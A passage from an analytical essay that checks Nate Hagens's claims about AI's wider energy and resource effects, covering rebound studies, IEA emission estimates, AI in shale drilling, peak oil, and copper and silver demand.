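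A probable reason is that people in rich countries already have about as much light as they want. Demand for AI may still be largely unmet, as demand for light was in 1850. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* argues this about models that reason at length, which can always use more computing on a harder problem. It predicts that even a further tenfold gain in hardware efficiency and a thousandfold gain in software efficiency would go into deeper reasoning and wider use. That is a reasonable guess about the next few years, though at some point customers will stop paying for longer answers.

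### Where the savings go

Hagens's shopping and Disneyland trips are examples of indirect rebound. This effect is usually modest when the money saved comes from using less energy. A US household that saves $100 on electricity avoids using somewhat under 600 kilowatt-hours. The US economy uses about one kilowatt-hour of energy per dollar of output, so spending the $100 on a typical mix of goods adds back about 100 kilowatt-hours. Spending it on a flight to Disneyland would add back several times as much, because fuel makes up around a quarter of an airline's costs.

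Most of what AI saves, however, is labor. If a company replaces a $60,000 translator with software, its owners have more to spend on things like flights, but the translator has less. Total spending rises only if the translator finds other useful work, so that the economy produces more than before. The savings then raise energy use because AI has made the economy grow, and counting the extra spending separately from that growth would count the same energy use twice.

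Luccioni and colleagues describe less obvious indirect effects. Apple's AI features run only on recent iPhones, which gives people a reason to replace a working phone. If a household robot frees up an afternoon, the effect on energy use depends on whether its owner spends the time reading or driving to the mall. Some indirect effects are beneficial. The large technology companies' contracts for wind and solar power make new projects less risky to finance, and some of the electricity goes to other users. Nobody has added up effects like these for AI.

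### What the economy-wide studies find

Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies that tried to measure all the effects together for energy efficiency in general. In 21 of them, researchers built a mathematical model of an economy in which producers and consumers respond to prices, ran it with and without an efficiency gain, and compared the energy use. These studies found an average rebound of 58% and a median of 55%. The other 12 used different methods, including statistical analysis of historical data, and found an average of 71%.

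On these averages, efficiency reduces energy use, but by less than half as much as an engineer would predict. That supports Hagens's doubts about efficiency as a solution, but not his prediction that efficiency gains will raise total energy use.

The estimates behind these averages vary widely. Modeled rebounds range from about 12% to more than 200% depending on the assumptions, and one historical study includes an implausible estimate of −2,716% for Brazil. Brockway and colleagues give particular weight to two studies. One modeled the world's 2006 energy policies and estimated a rebound of about 50% by 2030. The other used US data from 1973 to 2016 and found a rebound of about 100% after four years, which would mean that efficiency gains eventually saved no energy.

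There is also reason to expect AI's rebound to be larger than average. The 21 economic models all assume that an energy efficiency gain leaves workers and machines as productive as before. Brockway and colleagues note that many real technologies also make other inputs more productive, which raises output and could increase the rebound. Software that cuts a factory's payroll as well as its fuel bill would be one such technology.

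### AI's possible savings in other sectors

The case against Hagens is that AI could save more energy elsewhere than it uses. In a follow-up conversation with Hagens, his guest Schmachtenberger said that sensors along a gas pipeline and software to read them would obviously reduce leaks, and that small efficiency gains of this kind were going to happen. He doubted that AI would deliver breakthroughs such as nuclear fusion on any predictable schedule.

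In the best-known estimate, from 2025, the IEA calculated that companies and governments could cut energy-related carbon dioxide emissions by about 5% in 2035, or 1.4 billion tonnes, if they widely adopted AI applications that already exist. It expected data centers to cause about 300 million tonnes of emissions that year, or 500 million if AI grew very fast. The agency also warned that nothing currently ensures such wide adoption and that rebound could reduce the savings, so the 5% is best read as a potential before any rebound.

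With a rebound of 58%, about 590 million tonnes of the saving would remain, more than the data centers cause. The two would be equal at a rebound of 79%, or 64% in the fast-growth case. Estimates of the energy rebound don't apply exactly to emissions, but both thresholds are close enough to the averages in Brockway's review that it is uncertain whether AI would raise or lower emissions overall. Failure to adopt the applications would also reduce the saving, just as a large rebound would.

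Evidence from companies is limited. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a literature review, found that 42% of studies of particular applications report better environmental performance by firms. Many of them used indirect proxies for whether a firm had adopted AI. Research on system-wide effects was scarce and mostly conceptual. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) warns that growth from AI may fully cancel its efficiency gains, but research has not established that it will.

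### How much energy does growth need?

Hagens says that energy and economic output are over 99% correlated, and that 100 units of GDP growth need around 70 units of energy growth. That ratio describes the past well. According to Brockway and colleagues, world GDP grew by 3.1% a year between 1971 and 2018 and primary energy use by 2.0%, a ratio of 65 to 100. They also cite two comparisons across countries, in which 1% more income per person was associated with 0.7% and 0.89% more energy use. World energy use has never fallen over a sustained period while GDP kept growing. Britain and Denmark have cut energy use while growing for relatively short periods, partly by importing goods they used to make.

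At that ratio, the growth that Amodei foresees and Hagens objected to would require energy use to rise by 7 to 14% a year, three to six times the average of about 2.4% over the past 250 years. Hagens is also justified in saying "even with efficiency gains," because the historical ratio already includes half a century of efficiency improvements and whatever rebound they caused.

The 99% correlation doesn't establish the ratio, however, because a correlation measures how closely the points lie along a line, not how steep the line is. If an economy grows by 3% a year for fifty years while its energy use grows by 1%, the correlation between the two is still above 99%, but 100 units of growth need only about 33 units of energy. At that ratio, Amodei's growth would double energy use in roughly 10 to 21 years, rather than five to ten. Almost any two things that rise steadily will correlate this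 well, and the correlation doesn't show whether energy drives growth or growth drives energy use.

AI could raise or lower the energy used per dollar of economic output. Better software and drug designs need little energy per dollar, but robots that build factories and more robots need a great deal. Economists have never seen the world economy grow at anything like 20% a year, so any estimate of the ratio at that growth rate is an extrapolation.

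But Hagens's point doesn't depend on Amodei's numbers. If AI added just half a percentage point a year to world economic growth and Hagens's ratio held, after ten years the world would use about 3.5% more energy than it otherwise would, or roughly 6,000 TWh of energy of all kinds. That is several times the electricity that the IEA expects all data centers to use in 2030. If emissions rose by the same percentage, the increase would also cancel more than half of the agency's 5% saving.

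## Whether AI speeds up the extraction of oil and metals

Hagens first used the image of the larger straw to describe shale oil. In The Great Simplification's *Technology and Wealth* (2026), he described shale drilling as a wider straw rather than a bigger milkshake, because it mostly brings the "slurping sound" of depletion closer. He now applies the image to technology in general, and extends it beyond oil to soils, forests, fisheries and minerals.

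Oil barely flows through shale because the rock is so tight. Crews drill a long horizontal well, then fracture the rock by pumping in water at high pressure, with sand to prop the cracks open. In March 2024 Hagens said that operators in the shale fields of Texas and New Mexico were using AI to fracture two or three wells at once, because processing the data in real time made this safer and more efficient.

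He acknowledged that it might have happened without AI, and crews had been fracturing wells in pairs since about 2020. But software is taking over more of the job. Fortune (2025) reported that the fracturing company Liberty Energy expected algorithms to run its pumps everywhere by the end of 2025. It also reported that longer wells and simultaneous fracturing let the industry operate with fewer rigs, pumping fleets and people.

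Hagens complained that all this takes a lot of sand. He assumed a ton of sand per foot, 10,000-foot wells and 10 tons per truck, and concluded that each job needs thousands of truckloads. His figures give 1,000 truckloads per well, so he is right only if the job covers two or three wells. US highway weight limits allow a truck to carry closer to 25 tons, which would cut the number to about 400 per well. Fracturing two wells together takes no more sand than fracturing them one after the other. AI makes the industry use the sand sooner, but raises the total only if companies drill more wells because they are cheaper.

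### Faster oil or more oil

The recovery factor is the share of the oil in a reservoir that companies bring to the surface. Hagens put it at 5 to 8%, which is a figure for shale (companies recover about a third of the oil in ordinary fields). He thought AI might raise it to 7 to 10%, though he doubted this would happen. If it did, he said, AI would increase the amount of recoverable oil as well as the speed of extraction.

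Suppose a shale field has 100 billion barrels in place, and that AI could raise the recovery factor, the yearly output or both:

| Recovery factor | Yearly output (billion barrels) | Total recovered (billion barrels) | Years until empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.5 | 8 | 16 |
| 8% | 0.7 | 8 | 11.4 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 10 | 14.3 |

In the second row, AI only speeds up extraction, so the field yields the same amount of oil but empties almost five years earlier. In the last row, AI adds 2 billion barrels, but the field still empties sooner than it would have without AI, because the production rate rises by 40% and total recovery by only 25%. Real shale wells decline steeply from the start instead of producing at a constant rate, but the same reasoning applies.

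Hagens worries about both scarcity and the climate, and each worry applies to a different case. If AI only speeds up extraction, less oil is left for people who need it in twenty years, but the total amount of carbon burned stays the same. If AI increases the amount of oil that can be recovered, the shortage comes later and more carbon ends up in the air.

There is some reason to think the amount of recoverable oil could grow. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary and founder of Liberty Energy, says shale companies still recover only about 10% of the oil, according to JPT's *US Energy Secretary Urges Industry To Double Oil and Gas Output* (2026). That is already the highest share Hagens thought AI might help recover, but estimates of the oil in place are so rough that the two men may not disagree.

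The consultancy Wood Mackenzie makes a much bigger claim. Axios' *AI could unleash a trillion more barrels of oil* (2025) reports its estimate that AI could unlock an extra trillion barrels, or about 27 years of world consumption at today's rate. But Wood Mackenzie was promoting its own AI tool, which compares oil fields around the world to find the ones that could produce more. According to Energi Media's *A trillion more barrels of oil*, the firm said that the extra oil needs only "established best practices" already used elsewhere. The tool identifies promising fields, much as a good petroleum engineer could, but producing the extra oil depends on state-owned oil companies, which have so far been slow to invest and adopt those practices.

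### What AI has done for oil companies so far

Most of the evidence on costs and output comes from the industry. Saudi Aramco reported $2.6 billion of value from AI in 2025, according to Energy Today's *Oil and gas majors surge ahead in AI usage*. That is less than 60 cents per barrel, counting its gas as well as its oil. Common Dreams reported that the analyst firm Rystad Energy expects digital technology and AI to be worth nearly $500 billion to oil and gas producers between 2026 and 2030. That is just under $3 a barrel if spread over the world's oil production alone.

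A saving of $3 matters most for wells that are close to profitable. Hagens said in January 2026 that the billionaire Harold Hamm was giving up shale drilling because it made no profit at $60 a barrel, and that heavy oil from Venezuela's Orinoco belt needs more than $80 on average. AI could make some of Hamm's wells profitable at $60, but it would make little difference in the Orinoco.

Common Dreams also reports that the Norwegian company Equinor credited AI and new seismic methods with 27 discoveries. But very few of the oil, gas and chemicals executives whom EY (2025) surveyed said that specific new technologies had met their expectations. None of these sources compares similar wells drilled with and without AI, so we can't tell from them how much oil AI has added.

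In August, Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) described a peer-reviewed study led by Holly and Will Alpine, former Microsoft employees who now campaign on the emissions that AI enables, with researchers from Purdue University. They used a model of the world economy to estimate how energy markets would change if AI made both fossil fuel and renewable producers more productive. They found that AI could add emissions equal to 1 to 5% of the energy sector's 2024 total, or 3 to 13 times what data centers emit now. The upper end is as large as the emissions cut that the IEA thinks AI could bring in 2035.

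Of the 64 scenarios, emissions fell only in those where AI gave fossil fuels no productivity gain. This is good support for Hagens's claim that the effects of using AI could matter more than the electricity it consumes. But the researchers assumed the productivity gains, so the study isn't evidence of how big they are. It also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up fusion or long-duration energy storage. Michael Lazarus, who advised on the study, said he didn't know how anyone would model that.

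### The 92% of oil companies

In his 2024 conversation with Hagens, Schmachtenberger said that 92% of all oil companies were "in major contracts with AI companies" to develop their extraction. The show notes, in Resilience's *Silicon Dreams and Carbon Nightmares* (2024), repeat that these companies have contracts with AI companies.

The Civilization Research Institute's companion document to the episode, *AI, Climate and the Environment* (2024), makes a weaker claim. It says that 92% of oil and gas companies are investing in AI or plan to within two years, and links to *Applying AI in oil and gas*, an undated page by the accounting firm EY. The EY page gives the same figure and adds that half of executives had begun using AI. Neither source says that the figure refers to contracts or limits it to extraction, so a company that planned to buy AI only for its payroll department would count towards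 the 92%.

Better figures for the industry's use of AI are lower. IBM surveyed 105 oil and gas executives in 2025 and found that 44% used AI in exploration, according to DeSmog's *Can AI Slash Pollution?* (2025). In a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 57% of small producers in and around Texas neither used AI nor planned to, Energy Today reported. The big companies produce far more oil than the small ones, so Schmachtenberger's broader point that the industry is adopting AI still holds.

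### The oil peak that wasn't

On 4 February 2026 Hagens said he "was wrong" about one of his best-known forecasts. In mid-2020 he had said with 90% confidence that November 2018 would remain the all-time high for production of crude oil and condensate, a very light oil. He had since learned that production set a new record in the last quarter of 2025.

He had dismissed earlier records because they included natural gas liquids, ethanol and other fuels that he doesn't count as oil, but this one met his definition. The timing was also awkward, because only that October Hagens (2025) had told listeners in *Peak Oil Ponzi Pyramids and Planetary Boundaries* that peak oil was here, and that everyone he knew in the industry took it for granted that production was peaking or soon would.

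Anyone who gives 90% confidence should expect to be wrong one time in ten, and Hagens deserves credit for saying so plainly. He attributed the record oil production to debt, OPEC's decision to pump more, a delayed response to the high prices of 2022, and productivity gains from AI in finding and drilling for oil, but he didn't say how much each contributed. OPEC and its allies raised their production targets by nearly 3 million barrels a day during 2025, and world crude production is around 85 million, so OPEC alone could explain a record, and AI probably played a small part.

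By May, Hagens (2026) was putting the world "somewhere near the top of the carbon pulse, give or take" in a *Wide Boundary News* talk. He also asked whether the world might pass the peak and never quite know, because governments skew the data or companies keep them private. The worry about data is reasonable, but it makes his new forecast much harder to refute than the old one.

### Can limits stop AI if AI postpones limits?

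Hagens says both that physical limits will hold AI back and that AI will help people get around those limits for a while. Introducing his 2024 conversation with Schmachtenberger, he said he expected energy and other limits to arrive before his guest's scenarios of AI-driven catastrophe, though he deferred to Schmachtenberger. In January 2026, Hagens asked whether Amodei's "country of geniuses" might instead make us reach those limits sooner.

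The two claims can both be true if they describe different years. In March 2024 Hagens imagined crude production staying around 85 million barrels a day for a decade and then falling steeply, and said AI might extend the plateau. He cites IEA figures that imply world oil production would fall by about 7% a year without new drilling, so even modest help from AI could keep production level for longer. The drop afterwards would be worse if AI had only helped companies extract the same oil sooner.

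The correction makes the first claim look weaker, at least in the short term, because the limit he had been most sure of did not hold. It slightly strengthens the second claim. An oil peak would do little to stop AI directly, since data centers run on electricity and very little of the world's electricity comes from oil. AI drilling tools also do not ease the shortage of grid equipment and chips that now delays data centers.

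Hagens's view could seem to be confirmed by any outcome. He could attribute a rise in oil production to AI acting as a larger straw, and a fall to the world reaching its limits. Data from individual fields could settle part of this. If AI mostly speeds up extraction, fields that use it heavily should produce more at first, decline faster and end with about the same recovery factor as comparable fields. If their recovery factor rises substantially, he was wrong to doubt that AI increases the amount of recoverable oil.

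### Copper and silver

Hagens gives less evidence for his case on metals. In his reply to Amodei he said that expected copper needs were far above projected supply, even without electrification, but gave no figures. The day before, in The Great Simplification's *Wide Boundary News* (2026), he had quoted the mining investor Robert Friedland, who says the world uses 30 million tons of copper a year, of which only 4 million is recycled. Friedland also says that 3% economic growth would require mining as much copper in the next 18 years as in the past 10,000.

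Friedland's arithmetic is roughly right. If mining starts at 26 million tons a year and grows by 3% annually, it will produce about 610 million tons in 18 years, compared with around 700 million mined so far. But at 3% growth, annual use doubles about every 23 years, and people use about as much during each doubling as in all of history before it, so Friedland could have issued the same warning decades ago. Known reserves are close to a billion tons, so the more immediate problem is how long it takes to open a mine.

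Data centers are a small part of this demand. Craig Tindale, a private investor, told Hagens on The Great Simplification that a one-gigawatt AI data center takes 65 tons of copper and that the United States has 14 of them planned. Hagens replied, "Holy crap." At that rate, all 14 would take 910 tons, or 0.003% of what the world uses in a year. Tindale's figure is far too low, though. Industry estimates are usually around 27 tons per *megawatt*, which would bring the total to about 380,000 tons, still little more than 1% of one year's consumption.

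The IEA made a similar estimate in 2025, expecting data centers to need about half a million tonnes of copper in 2030, roughly 2% of world demand. Electric cars, at around 80 kilograms each, already use more than twice that much. Solar power uses more than electric cars, and power grids use more than either. If copper runs short, AI will be a minor cause. AI matters more for the supply of gallium, a metal used in some chips and power electronics. The IEA expected data centers in 2030 to need over a tenth of today's gallium supply, and China refines nearly all of that supply. Tindale worries that China will restrict exports of metals according to what buyers want them for, which could stop a data center long before a shortage of metal in the ground did.

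Hagens gave the most numbers about silver, and they are slightly inconsistent. On 28 January he cited a JPMorgan chart showing that silver makes up 30% of the cost of a solar panel at $80 an ounce, and said this meant 45 to 50% at $115. A day later he said 40%, which is nearly right. If a $100 panel contains $30 of silver at $80 an ounce, then at $115 the silver costs $43 and the panel $113, so silver's share is 38%. The panel costs 13% more, but the cost of a solar farm rises by much less because panels are only part of it.

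The price of silver is also weak evidence of a physical shortage. Hagens recalled in The Great Simplification's *Could the West Lose the Resource Wars* (2026) that silver went from about $58 to $120 an ounce in roughly two months. The need for solar panels and data centers did not double in that time. In January, he had pointed out that traders held March contracts for almost twice as much silver as the exchange had in its warehouse.

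### New supply, recycling and substitution

Economists would reply that high prices solve most shortages because miners open new mines, scrap dealers collect more, and manufacturers switch to other materials, such as aluminum in power lines or copper instead of silver in solar cells. The Payne Institute's *“Dr. Copper” has a new diagnosis, and it’s not great* (2026) reports that the price of copper was falling by March 2026 and links the decline to weaker optimism about growth.

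Hagens accepts that some substitution will happen but says it has limits, and he uses silver as an example. Tindale says that 72% of silver is a by-product of refining copper, zinc and lead, so a high silver price does little to increase supply unless those metals are worth mining too.

Recycling can meet only part of a growing demand for metal. If copper stays in use for 25 years and demand grows by 3% a year, perfect recycling of everything scrapped today would supply only 48% of today's demand, because people bought less than half as much copper 25 years ago. Hagens made a related point when Tindale described extracting metals from the ash of coal power stations. He said you would need just as much ash again in five or twenty years. Both objections become much weaker if demand stops growing, as Hagens thinks it should. The straw is also a poorer image for metals than for oil, because copper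 can be reused after it is scrapped, while oil is burned.

More generally, Hagens said in January that there is plenty of oil, but each successive batch costs more and delivers less to society. Miners likewise have to dig up more rock per ton of copper as the richest ores run out. AI, by contrast, makes extraction more efficient. Tindale says that it already helps companies choose where to drill, and that some mines have raised the share of time their trucks are available from 80% to 98%, which gives them over a fifth more working hours from the same trucks. Whether metals become scarcer in practice depends on which effect is larger, which Hagens hasn't tried to estimate.

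Cheaper mining would not address his other objection, which is ecological. In May he spoke about the Boundary Waters, a lake wilderness in northern Minnesota that had just been opened to copper, nickel and cobalt mining after a long legal battle. He knows the place well and called the decision an emotional blow. Data centers would use only a little of that copper. The larger risk from AI is the one Schmachtenberger described in 2024. He said better exploration would make it profitable to mine places that had not been worth mining before, and that ecosystems would become mines as a result.
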